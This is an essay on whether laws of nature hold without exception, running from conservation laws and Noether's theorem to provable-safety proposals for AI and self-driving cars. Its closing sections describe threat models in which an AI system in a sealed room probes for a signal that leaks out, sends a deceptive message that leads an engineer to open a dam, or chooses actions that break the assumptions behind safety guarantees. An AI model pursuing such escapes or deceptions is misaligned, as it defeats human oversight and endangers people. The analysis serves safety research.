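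White recommends writing down every step by which a programme is supposed to work and testing each one. For the nutrition projects, this means checking whether mothers come to the centres, workers pick out the right children, those children eat the extra food, and the person who gets the advice can act on it. Pemberton and Cartwright similarly think trials are most useful to researchers who already know a good deal about the structure they are studying.

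A trial in the new place avoids much of this extrapolation, though even a good local trial can mislead if a national programme cannot find and train enough workers. The Bangladesh project was supposed to provide such local evidence by expanding in stages as results came in. Instead, the World Bank decided on a national programme before anyone had thoroughly evaluated the original project. According to White, the national programme was foundering three years after it began, and it closed early.

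## Conservation laws and symmetries as laws without exceptions

The nutrition programme in Bangladesh failed partly because its planners had overlooked some influences. To hold without exception, a law would have to allow for every disturbing factor, including unknown ones. The conservation laws of physics come closest to this. Under these laws, quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge are never created or destroyed.

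### Keeping account of what crosses the boundary

"The energy of an isolated system is constant" looks like a hedged law, because "isolated" excludes outside influences and no real system is perfectly isolated. But physicists also have a version without this condition. For any region,

rate of change of the energy inside = rate of flow in − rate of flow out.

Suppose a heater supplies a room with 2,000 joules a second while 1,500 escape through the walls. The energy in the room rises by 500 joules a second. If someone opens a window and another 800 joules a second escape, the energy in the room falls by 300 joules a second. The open window is a disturbing factor that makes the rule "this heater warms the room" false, but the law of conservation of energy still holds because the heat leaving through the window is part of the outflow.

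For smaller and smaller regions, this becomes the continuity equation,

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**j** = 0,

where ρ is the amount of energy per unit volume, **j** its flow, and ∇·**j** the net outflow from each point. The equation also rules out energy that vanishes in one place and appears at the same moment in another, which would leave the total unchanged.

Someone could protect the equation from any failure by inventing an invisible flow whenever the figures do not balance. The equation has content only if the flow can be detected in other ways, as with the air forces on Neurath's banknote.

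Earman and Roberts observe that physicists state other fundamental laws just as unconditionally. Einstein's equation, for example, relates the curvature of spacetime to the *total* energy and momentum of matter, with no clause about interference. They claim that if such theories are true, some laws need no ceteris paribus clause, but they add that the world may, for all anyone knows, be too messy for exact laws.

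### Noether's theorem

Noether (1918), in *Invariant Variation Problems*, showed that conservation laws are connected to symmetries, which are changes that leave a system's laws the same. The theorem applies to theories that can be derived from an action. The action is the sum, over the system's whole history, of a function called the Lagrangian, which in simple mechanics is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Every continuous symmetry of the action (one that can be carried out in arbitrarily small steps) gives a conserved quantity. That quantity is energy if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum if they are the same in all places.

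The proof for momentum is short. Take two bodies on a line, with masses m₁ and m₂, positions x₁ and x₂, and velocities v₁ and v₂. If the laws are the same everywhere, moving both bodies by the same distance a makes no difference:

L(x₁ + a, x₂ + a, v₁, v₂) = L(x₁, x₂, v₁, v₂).

Since L does not change with a,

∂L/∂x₁ + ∂L/∂x₂ = 0.

The equation of motion for each body is d(mᵢvᵢ)/dt = ∂L/∂xᵢ. Adding the two equations gives

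d(m₁v₁ + m₂v₂)/dt = 0,

so the total momentum is constant. The proof never mentions what kind of force acts between the bodies.

A falling ball lacks this symmetry because its potential energy depends on its height, and so it gains momentum. Once again, one deals with the outside influence by including it in the system. If the ball and the Earth are moved together, their potential energy doesn't change, and their total momentum stays the same as the ball falls.

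Noether also proved the converse, that a conservation law of this kind implies a symmetry. Conservation of momentum therefore depends on the laws being the same everywhere, which is a definite condition on the laws themselves rather than an assumption that nothing will interfere in a particular case.

### Constraint or coincidence

Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, distinguishes two ways that energy conservation could hold. It could be a coincidence, with gravity, electric forces and every other force that exists each happening to conserve energy, or it could be a constraint that any force would have to satisfy. The test is whether energy would still have been conserved if there had been additional kinds of force.

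Lange's example is Archimedes' principle, that the upward push on a submerged body equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. Suppose a one-litre stone with a mass of 2.5 kg lies under water. When someone slowly raises it by a distance d, a litre of water, with a mass of 1 kg, moves down by d to take its place. If energy is conserved and friction is negligible, the work done is

F d = 2.5 g d − 1.0 g d,

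where g is the strength of gravity. The force needed is 14.7 newtons instead of the 24.5 needed in air. The difference, 9.8 newtons, is the weight of a litre of water.

One can also derive Archimedes' principle from the water pressure on each part of a submerged stone, assuming that water left to itself stays at rest. Newton's second law would allow an extra force that made still water start circulating, but such a force would create energy. Energy conservation explains why there is no such force if it is a constraint on forces, but if it is a coincidence, each actual force leaves still water at rest for its own separate reason.

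Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles*, leaves it to science to decide whether conservation laws really are constraints. Noether's theorem cannot settle the question, since it connects symmetry and conservation without showing which explains the other. Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, argues that the same law can play both roles in different contexts, without really being one or the other.

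That may be right about explanation, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether an undiscovered force will conserve energy. The history of physics offers some evidence. Physicists in 1890 knew of gravity and electromagnetism, but not of the two forces that act inside atomic nuclei, so we can check which conservation laws still held after those forces were discovered.

### Beta decay and the missing energy

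In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and turns into a nucleus of another element. If nothing else came out, every electron from the same kind of nucleus would carry almost exactly the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the energies were spread over a wide range. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the total heat from decaying bismuth to check whether the electrons had lost energy on their way out. They found about 0.35 million electronvolts per decay, while the fastest electrons carried about 1.05 million, so on average two thirds of the energy was missing.

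Niels Bohr was prepared to conclude that energy was conserved only on average in beta decay. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried away the missing energy. The particle also had to balance the momentum and spin and be able to cause reactions elsewhere, so the proposal was more than an empty excuse. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected such reactions next to a nuclear reactor. Like Neptune, the neutrino could be detected independently of the discrepancy that had prompted its proposal, and energy conservation held for a new kind of force.

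### A symmetry that failed

Physicists had assumed that the mirror image of any natural process can also occur, and they called the associated conserved quantity parity. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this assumption for the weak force, which causes beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. Their results, published in 1957, showed that more electrons came out against the direction of the spin than along it. In the mirror image, more would come out along the spin, which does not occur, so the weak force violates mirror symmetry.

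Gravity, electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force all conserve parity, so their conservation of it was a coincidence in Lange's sense. Noether's theorem does not apply to parity, because the theorem covers continuous symmetries and a mirror reflection cannot be built up from small steps. Physicists restricted the law to the forces that obey it and looked for a replacement, rather than adding "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts say physicists do this when a candidate for a fundamental law has exceptions. The first replacement, which combined mirror reflection with swapping matter for antimatter, failed in 1964.

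### Waiting for a proton to decay

Physicists do not yet know whether baryon number is always conserved. Protons and neutrons each count as one baryon, and no one has ever observed the total change. The proton is the lightest baryon, so if the number is conserved, a proton on its own can never decay. But Lange notes that this conservation may be what physicists call an accidental symmetry, which merely reflects the forces at work at low energies. In that case, protons may eventually decay, and the conservation law could not explain why they have lasted so long.

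Researchers use the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan to search a huge tank of water for the flashes that a decaying proton would produce. The main search used 22,500 tonnes of water, which contain about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If a proton lasted 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on average, about one of them would decay every three years. After the equivalent of about 20 years of observation, the team reported in 2020 that it had found no convincing case. It concluded that the average lifetime for the most closely studied kind of decay, into a positron and a pion, is at least 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe.

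This is extremely strong evidence that baryon number is *almost* conserved, but much weaker evidence that there are no exceptions at all, and many theories that unify the forces predict some. There is a better case that electric charge is conserved without exception. The electron is the lightest charged particle, so it could decay only if charge were not conserved. Searches for one such decay have also found nothing, and charge conservation follows from a continuous symmetry of electromagnetism.

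Paul Teller doubts that any conservation law is exactly right. No experiment can prove him wrong, since a violation may always be too small to detect. But his doubt doesn't show that these laws need a ceteris paribus clause, because a law can be slightly false even when nothing interferes. If one proton in 10³⁵ decayed each year, "baryon number never changes" would be false even for a perfectly shielded proton, so adding "if nothing interferes" would not make it true.

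### Energy in an expanding universe

The most serious difficulty for energy conservation comes from general relativity. As the universe expands, the wavelength of light travelling through it stretches, and light with a longer wavelength has less energy. The oldest light we can see has stretched by a factor of about 1,100, so each photon has about a thousandth of its original energy.

No leak explains the loss. Consider a region that grows with the universe, so that as much light enters as leaves. If E is the energy of the light inside, V the volume and p the pressure, then

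dE = −p dV.

For light, p = E/3V and dE = −p dV, so E is proportional to 1/V^(1/3), and the energy halves when all distances double. A gas that pushes out a piston also loses energy according to dE = −p dV, but the piston gains that energy. The expanding universe has no piston to gain the energy that light loses.

Noether's theorem shows why one should not expect the total energy of an expanding universe to stay constant. Such a universe is not the same at different times, so it lacks the symmetry that would guarantee conservation. The problem had already troubled David Hilbert and other mathematicians in Göttingen, and *The Noether theorems in context* (2020) recounts how Noether found the reason for it in the winter and spring of 1918. General relativity lets one relabel the points of spacetime in arbitrarily many ways. Noether's second theorem covers such symmetries and yields only what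 she called "improper" conservation laws, which *On the wonderfulness of Noether's theorems, 100 years later, and Routh reduction* (2018) traces to mathematical identities. Noether presented this as a proof of Hilbert's assertion that energy conservation "proper" fails in general relativity.

Even where total energy is not conserved, the continuity equation for energy is as accurate as one likes in a small enough region over a short enough time, and the equation above gives the exact loss for the larger region. General relativity therefore replaces "energy is always conserved" with another law that needs no list of disturbing factors. The continuity equation for electric charge needs no replacement, because it gives a constant total in an expanding universe too.

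### Exceptions without interference

The second law of thermodynamics has exceptions of a different kind. Earman and Roberts called it a near-law because large violations are so unlikely. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, argues that such laws are *minutis rectis* ("the details being right") laws rather than ceteris paribus laws. The second law applies to isolated systems, so nothing outside can interfere, but entropy can still fall if the molecules start in one of certain rare arrangements.

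In a gas of ten molecules, the chance that all ten are in the left half of their box at any moment is 1 in 1,024. For 100 molecules, it is about 1 in 10³⁰. Better shielding does not change these probabilities. Adding "unless the molecules are arranged so that entropy falls" to the second law of thermodynamics would exclude the exceptions, but it would also make the law nearly empty.

Many laws can fail either with or without outside interference. Ecologists use an equation in which a population grows more slowly as it approaches the largest size its habitat can support. The equation can fail because of outside interference, such as a cull. But even when nothing interferes, the population may shrink because its members happen to be spread out in an unlucky way.

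This causes trouble for Woodward's approach, which relies on what would happen under an intervention. If someone had put an ice cube into a glass of hot water, the ice and water might have started in one of the rare states in which ice grows, so it seems wrong to say that the ice definitely would have melted. Fenton-Glynn prefers to treat the second law as an approximation to a stricter law about probabilities. Melting a gram of ice in water at 20 °C raises the total entropy by about 0.08 joules per degree. Physicists estimate the chance of the reverse by dividing this increase by Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and raising e to the negative of the result. That chance is roughly e^(−6×10²¹), so for practical purposes the ice would have melted.

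The probabilities still depend on an assumption about how likely each starting arrangement is, which does not follow from the laws of motion. The second law of thermodynamics is therefore a good example of a law that needs no qualification about interference, but a poorer candidate than conservation of charge for a law without exceptions.

### Are the laws of everyday physics complete?

Even if some conservation laws are exact, unknown forces might obey them and still disturb ordinary objects. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks this possibility has been ruled out. In *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, he defends the title's claim against sceptical readers. These laws make up what physicists call the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity.

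The argument relies on quantum field theory, which treats particles as disturbances in fields. To affect a table or a brain, an unknown field would have to act on electrons or atomic nuclei. But according to the theory, if a particle can push on electrons, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can also create it. Experimenters have looked for new particles at energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts per molecule. Some particles may be too heavy to create or interact too weakly to notice, but then their effect on a table should be negligible too.

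Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, sets out the reasoning physicists use to estimate such effects. Each possible interaction has a number d, its mass dimension. If new physics begins at a high energy Λ(high), interactions with d greater than 4 have their strength at a lower energy Λ reduced by a factor of

(Λ / Λ(high))^(d−4).

With d = 6, new physics at 10¹² electronvolts and chemistry at 10, the factor is 10⁻²².

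Carroll's claim does not extend to dark matter, the interiors of black holes or the first moments of the universe, and knowing the laws does not let anyone calculate what a cell or a banknote will do. But the claim is hedged in a definite way, since the Core Theory would hold without exception, to within a tiny error, wherever energies are low enough and gravity is weak. Everyday life falls well within those conditions, so the claim would directly answer Cartwright's view of laws as a patchwork.

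Ruetsche doubts that the suppression factor can support such strong conclusions, though she is criticizing a different one from Carroll's, about which quantum field theories physicists should expect to find. The factor appears because physicists express the strength of each interaction in units that change with the energy, and it disappears if the units are fixed. This objection seems less damaging to Carroll, because each experiment takes place at a particular energy. To a first approximation, the effect of an interaction with d = 6 is proportional to the square of that energy, whatever the units.

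Her other example, beta decay, is more awkward for Carroll. An early theory describes it with a d = 6 interaction, which is suppressed at low energies, yet beta decay occurs in every human body. A very weak effect can matter if no stronger force produces the same result. Carroll can answer that beta decay is part of the Core Theory and that experimenters found it long ago, but an undiscovered effect would not be unimportant just because it was small.

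The biggest assumption is that any new influence would fit into quantum field theory. *Challenges to Effective Realism* discusses Ruetsche's earlier worry that physicists may be comparing too narrow a range of theories. Cartwright could raise the same worry, since she denies that physicists have shown they can represent every influence in this way. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, Adlam (2024) questions another common belief, that what happens at large scales always depends entirely on smaller ones. However, Adlam's doubts concern distances far smaller than an atom, so they give little reason to expect everyday objects such as tables to behave in unexpected ways.

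Carroll has also said that nonphysical minds acting on matter would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) calls this an exaggeration, because many results of quantum field theory have no obvious connection with the question. A mind that acted on a brain at particular times would break the symmetry on which energy conservation depends, so the law cannot rule out such a mind unless one assumes that the symmetry holds in the brain. The better argument against such influences is that physicists have never needed them to explain the results of careful experiments on matter.

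### How little conservation laws determine

Exact conservation laws would still leave most of what happens open. Suppose a 2-kilogram puck slides at 3 metres per second into a 1-kilogram puck at rest, and both can move only along a line. If the collision is elastic, meaning that no kinetic energy turns into heat or sound, then

2v₁ + v₂ = 6 (momentum)

v₁² + ½v₂² = 9 (kinetic energy).

These equations have two solutions. In one, the velocities remain 3 and 0 metres per second. In the other, they become 1 and 4. If the pucks collide elastically and cannot pass through each other, the conservation laws determine that the second solution is the result. But these laws do not guarantee that the collision is elastic. Energy and momentum are also conserved if the pucks stick together, in which case both move off at 2 metres per second and 3 joules become heat.

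On an open sheet of ice, there is less to go on. Each puck's final velocity has two components, which makes four unknowns. Momentum gives two equations and energy gives one, so one quantity remains free. Suppose a 1-kilogram puck moving at 5 metres per second strikes an identical one at rest. Conservation requires them to separate at right angles (unless one of them stops), but not at any particular angle to the original path. For smooth, hard pucks 8 cm across, the angle depends on how far off-centre the hit is:

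| Distance off-centre | Struck puck | First puck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | straight ahead at 5 m/s | stops |
| 4.8 cm | 37° to one side at 4 m/s | 53° to the other at 3 m/s |
| 6.9 cm | 60° to one side at 2.5 m/s | 30° to the other at 4.3 m/s |

All three results conserve energy and momentum. If the pucks contained magnets that repelled each other, the same distances would lead to different angles, so one also needs to know the force.

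The gap between the number of conservation laws and the number of quantities needed to describe a system grows quickly with the number of bodies. The symmetries of space and time in special relativity give ten conservation laws. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and it takes six numbers to describe the position and velocity of each one.

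## Safety guarantees for AI systems derived from physical laws

Conservation laws don't determine most of what happens, but nobody, however clever, can do what they rule out. Some researchers hope to control artificial intelligence (AI) on this principle. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that even an AI system far more intelligent than people cannot do what is provably impossible, such as build a perpetual motion machine. They want engineers to build hardware that makes dangerous actions impossible in much the same sense.

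Under their plan, a program would come with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules, and a computer chip would check the proof before running the program. Drones and machines that make DNA would also require a proof before acting. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. One checker that can handle nearly all of mathematics is only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system write both the program and the proof, as long as they trust the checker and the hardware it runs on.

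*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least that the probability of failure is below some bound.

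In the most ambitious version, someone would prove that the world model is a sound simplification of the fundamental laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Carroll, think physicists know those laws well enough, as long as the specification also keeps the system out of conditions where the laws might fail.

### The two programmes in 2026

Dalrymple pursued the idea as director of a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA said the leading AI systems had advanced so fast that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools, and would instead make the tools more powerful. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on these tools and their use in cybersecurity, with Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA has cancelled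 the part that was meant to develop a general-purpose way of working with safeguarded AI.

The approach suits cybersecurity because a program's environment consists largely of other programs, which have exact written rules, whereas physical environments are harder to describe.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depended on AI systems learning to write proofs, and these systems now regularly produce computer-checked proofs of new theorems. But the worldwide standard for proof-checking hardware that they called for does not exist. They also listed as an open problem how to limit the error in describing a physical device as a computation. Any such description is approximate, and better theorem-proving does not solve this problem.

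### The assumptions behind the proof

Let A stand for the assumptions of the world model, for example about how well a car's brakes work. The verifier proves that if A holds, the probability of harm is at most ε. If A fails, the proof gives no information, so one has to allow for the worst. The overall bound is therefore

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(not A).

If ε is 10^-9 and the probability that some assumption fails, P(not A), is 10^-3, the bound ε + P(not A) is 0.001000001. Nearly all of it comes from the assumptions. Using a better verifier to reduce ε to 10^-12 would barely change the bound, whereas halving P(not A) would nearly halve it.

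"The system is safe" is short for "the system is safe if A holds", where the assumption A has the same role as Hempel's provisos. One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of P(not A), the probability that A is false. The Gravity Probe B team carefully studied 133 possible disturbances and was wrong about one.

The bound may be too pessimistic, since a failed assumption does not always lead to harm. If one failure in a hundred does, the figure falls to about 10^-5, which is still 10,000 times ε.

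Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most δ of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With one step a second and δ equal to one in a million, this lower bound is 92 per cent after a day and 7 per cent after 30 days. One remedy they suggest is to let a system run for a limited time and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

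Some assumptions are easy to overlook because they are part of the calculation of ε. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million times. If fog blinds both of them once in 100,000 times, they will both miss it about a thousand times more often than that.

### How far behind the next car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the company Mobileye, sets a target of at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, compared with about one per million for human drivers. Demonstrating this by test driving would take some 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the software. The paper instead proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a method based on driving rules from which one can prove safety.

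The simplest rule is for one car following another in a single lane. The car in front may suddenly brake at a rate of up to b(front). The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b(rear) or harder. If their speeds are v(front) and v(rear), the gap between them must be at least

d = v(rear)ρ + ½aρ² + (v(rear) + aρ)² / 2b(rear) − v(front)² / 2b(front).

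The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, any gap is enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof of this rule, based on the differential equations for the cars' motion.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists sample values: ρ is 0.3 seconds, a is 2 metres per second per second, b(rear) is 4 and b(front) is 8. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), then

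d = 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 ≈ 70 metres.

Suppose the rear car's brakes have overheated and slow it by only 3 metres per second per second. Its braking distance grows to 156 metres and the gap it needs to 109 metres. If it has kept the 70 metres that the rule requires, it hits the car in front at 55 km/h in the worst case the formula allows for. The theorem is still true, but its premise about the brakes was false, like the premise that the two balls carried no charge.

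| What happens | Gap needed at 108 km/h |
|---|---|
| Both cars brake as assumed | 70 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 81 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 109 m |
| The front car stops dead | 126 m |

Many modern cars can brake at about 10 metres per second per second on a dry road, so the sample value of 8 does not cover them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that their proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than assumed, and that the car behind cannot know how hard the one in front can brake. The safest choice would be to treat every car ahead as stationary, but a lane of 5-metre cars would then carry about 820 an hour at this speed instead of 1,440. The researchers want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

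Hasuo also excludes some physically possible events, such as a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it at once, on the grounds that nobody would hold the car behind responsible. Other rules likewise assume that other drivers behave responsibly. The method therefore guarantees only that a car will not *cause* an accident. This is a sensible standard for a court, but a passenger might expect more from a car described as "safe".

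Apart from the comet, the assumptions behind the following-distance rule are definite, and engineers can measure most of what they mention. Engineers can test brakes on a bench and need not repeat those tests every time the software changes, which is a real advantage over road testing alone. However, to claim a rate of one fatal accident in a billion hours, they would need evidence that dangerous failures of the assumptions are just as rare. That evidence may be nearly as hard to get as the 30 billion miles of test driving that the proof was meant to replace.

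### Can a proof be about a machine?

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish only what an abstract program does on an abstract machine, where every instruction has the effect its definition gives it. A real computer is a physical object, and only experience can show that it behaves like the abstract one.

In an abstract model of computer memory, a cell keeps its value until a program writes a new one. But in many real chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change values in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

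Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the hardware. A secure device might have sensors for temperature, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. This would be a nomological machine in Cartwright's sense, with shielding that gives a warning when it fails. Ideally, they would prove that the device detects every physically possible attack. But that proof would also be about a model of the device, so Fetzer's objection would apply again. The guarantee can therefore never be as certain as the mathematics, though it could still be very strong.

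A further argument for insisting on proofs uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every situation that satisfies certain axioms, it can be proved from them. So if no proof from the axioms exists that a system is safe, the system is unsafe in some situation that satisfies them, and a capable enough AI system might bring that situation about. But the axioms may leave out a fact that makes the situation impossible in the real world. And if the axioms are false of the real device, as they are when reading its memory changes what is stored there, a proof from them does not guarantee that the device is safe.

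### Dickson and Omohundro

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that deriving safety guarantees for AI systems from physical laws would require complete rules for fields such as chemistry and biology, as well as detailed data about the initial state of the world, and that we have neither. Engineers had used a verification tool on the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The tool covered only software errors, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission. Dickson thought that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

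Omohundro replied that physicists already know the fundamental laws that matter here, and that each branch of engineering has its own models grounded in them. A proof does not always need a simulation, either. For a weight that bounces on a spring of stiffness k, conservation of energy sets a limit on its distance x from the resting point:

x ≤ √(2E/k),

where E is the energy of the motion. If k is 100 newtons per metre and E is half a joule, the weight will never be more than 10 cm from its resting point, however long it bounces. Omohundro added that people need not verify whatever systems they happen to have, because they can design new ones to be verifiable.

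The limit on the spring holds only if nobody pushes the weight, and an engineer cannot tell from the laws of physics whether somebody will. The laws themselves are the most secure of the assumptions in A. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. That seems a minor risk. General relativity shifted the predicted perihelion of Mercury by 43 arcseconds a century, but it made no practical difference to the stopping distance of a car. Overheated brakes are much more likely to invalidate a guarantee about that distance. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

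Omohundro's point about design is stronger. It holds for locks and chips, which engineers can build so that a proof applies to them, but engineers cannot redesign the people, bacteria and weather around these devices.

Some defenders of the proposals answered that Dickson had chosen the hardest case. To avoid making any pathogen on a fixed list, a DNA synthesis machine only has to compare sequences, without simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both this kind of guarantee and the more ambitious one that Dickson attacked. The simpler guarantee looks achievable, but it doesn't protect against pathogens missing from the list.

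### Models that allow for more than happens

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, objects that anyone who uses a world model must then show that it matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. The talk also argues that the neural networks behind modern AI, with billions of parameters, are far too large to verify.

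Hasuo describes a design that partly addresses the second complaint. A complicated controller drives the car most of the time, and a simple one takes over when the gap gets close to the limit. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the switch between the two.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the first complaint by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also recommend conservative overapproximation, in which the model includes everything that might happen and does not have to predict what will. The following-distance rule, for example, covers every way the driver ahead might brake, up to the assumed limit, without predicting when the driver will do so. For people in general, the model could specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to prove the system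 safe for each one.

This is the best reply to Hatfield-Dodds, because it is much easier to show that reality lies within wide limits than that a model is accurate. But as the limits widen, the verifier has to forbid more, just as the 126-metre gap nearly halves the traffic. A verifier for a chatbot might be able to approve very little, because a model that included everything a person might do after reading a message would include terrible things after almost any message.

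Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the system might choose.

Recent research suggests that such models are still far off. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) describes simplified physical models with proven limits on their errors, one of which helped to control the cooling of a data centre. But engineers had to calibrate these models separately for each site, and the guarantees held for only seconds. AI systems can also learn world models from data. These transfer better to new settings, but mostly lack proven limits on their errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn,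 Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) finds that methods for verifying AI systems while they learn either need strong assumptions about the systems' surroundings or do not scale to large problems. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has not encountered the forklifts that use it.

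Ghosh proposes that a model should either predict a result within a proven tolerance or report that it cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want monitors that detect signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup system ready to take over. This helps only if the warning comes early enough. A monitor that detects ice on the road can lengthen the gap to the car ahead in time, but when it detects that the car ahead is braking too hard, the gap may already be too short. The AI system's own actions may cause other assumptions to fail.

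### Limits that need no shielding

Some guarantees need hardly any world model. A battery rated at 100 watt-hours holds 360,000 joules. A 2-kilogram drone with no other source of energy cannot climb more than about 18 km on that battery, whatever software it runs. A rising current of air could carry it higher, but energy conservation already accounts for energy from outside, so the law holds whether or not the drone is shielded. Likewise, no signal from the drone can travel faster than light.

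By contrast, a guarantee that the drone will not fly into a crowd depends on the drone's sensors and software, the wind, and what the people in the crowd do.

The limits that need no shielding rule out very little harm. A Wi-Fi transmitter that uses 1 watt to send 10 million bits a second spends a ten-millionth of a joule on each bit. A message of 1,000 characters, or about 8,000 bits, therefore takes 0.0008 joules, which is less than a thousandth of the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. The drone's battery could send 450 million such messages. The speed of light is not much of an obstacle either, since a message travelling at that speed could reach the far side of the Earth in about 0.07 seconds.

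A message can lead to damage even when the energy that does the damage comes from another source. If an engineer opens the gates of a dam because of a deceptive message, the falling water supplies the energy, which violates no conservation law. Sending a harmless message of the same length would have taken just as much energy.

Putting the computer in a sealed metal room that blocks radio signals could prevent the message, but the guarantee would depend on the metal, the door, and the people who go in and out.

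## AI agents as a source of interference

Rust could eventually make a hole in the sealed metal room and let a radio signal out. The AI system inside could also get a signal out by trying different ones until one leaked past the door. Rust is an indifferent disturbance because where it eats through the metal doesn't depend on whether a hole there would be useful to anyone. The AI system is an adaptive disturbance if it chooses what to try next based on what has worked so far.

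Shielding is much harder to rely on when an agent is searching for gaps in it. Most of the disturbances that physicists deal with do not adapt to efforts to account for them. Jupiter's pull on Mercury is the same whether or not astronomers include it in their equations. People do adapt to economic policy, which is the basis of the Lucas critique, but workers who revise their expectations of inflation are not usually trying to defeat the policy.

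### Nature does not change its tactics

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described this difference in terms of two devils. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who bluffs, and who changes tactics when someone sees through them. The Augustinian devil is disorder, which may be hard to understand but doesn't change to confuse people once they understand it. Wiener thought scientists face only the Augustinian devil. A physicist can therefore fail many times and still make a discovery, whereas a chess player may lose through a single mistake.

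Bridge building has made progress against indifferent disturbances such as wind, which did not shift toward new weaknesses as bridges improved. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes a field in which progress was harder. Computers identify users by exchanging messages according to a fixed protocol. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely found errors in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham blamed the presence of a hostile opponent who can alter the messages at will.

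Wiener also warned against seeing opponents everywhere, since a scientist who guards against deliberate tricks when studying nature will waste a lot of effort. The same is true of engineers, so it matters whether a given AI system is more like the wind or the chess player.

### How search changes a failure rate

Let u be something the AI system might do, π(u) the probability that it does u, and P(not A | u) the chance that some assumption behind the safety guarantee fails if it does. Then

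P(not A) = Σ π(u) P(not A | u),

where the sum covers everything the system could do. P(not A) is the term that usually dominates the bound on harm.

If rust is the threat to an assumption A, the probability that A fails, P(not A | u), is the same whatever action u the system takes. Engineers can then estimate it from how often similar rooms have leaked. If P(not A | u) varies with u, engineers can use past failures to estimate the rate only for the mix of actions that systems took in the past. A system that always took the action most likely to break A would raise P(not A) to the largest value of P(not A | u).

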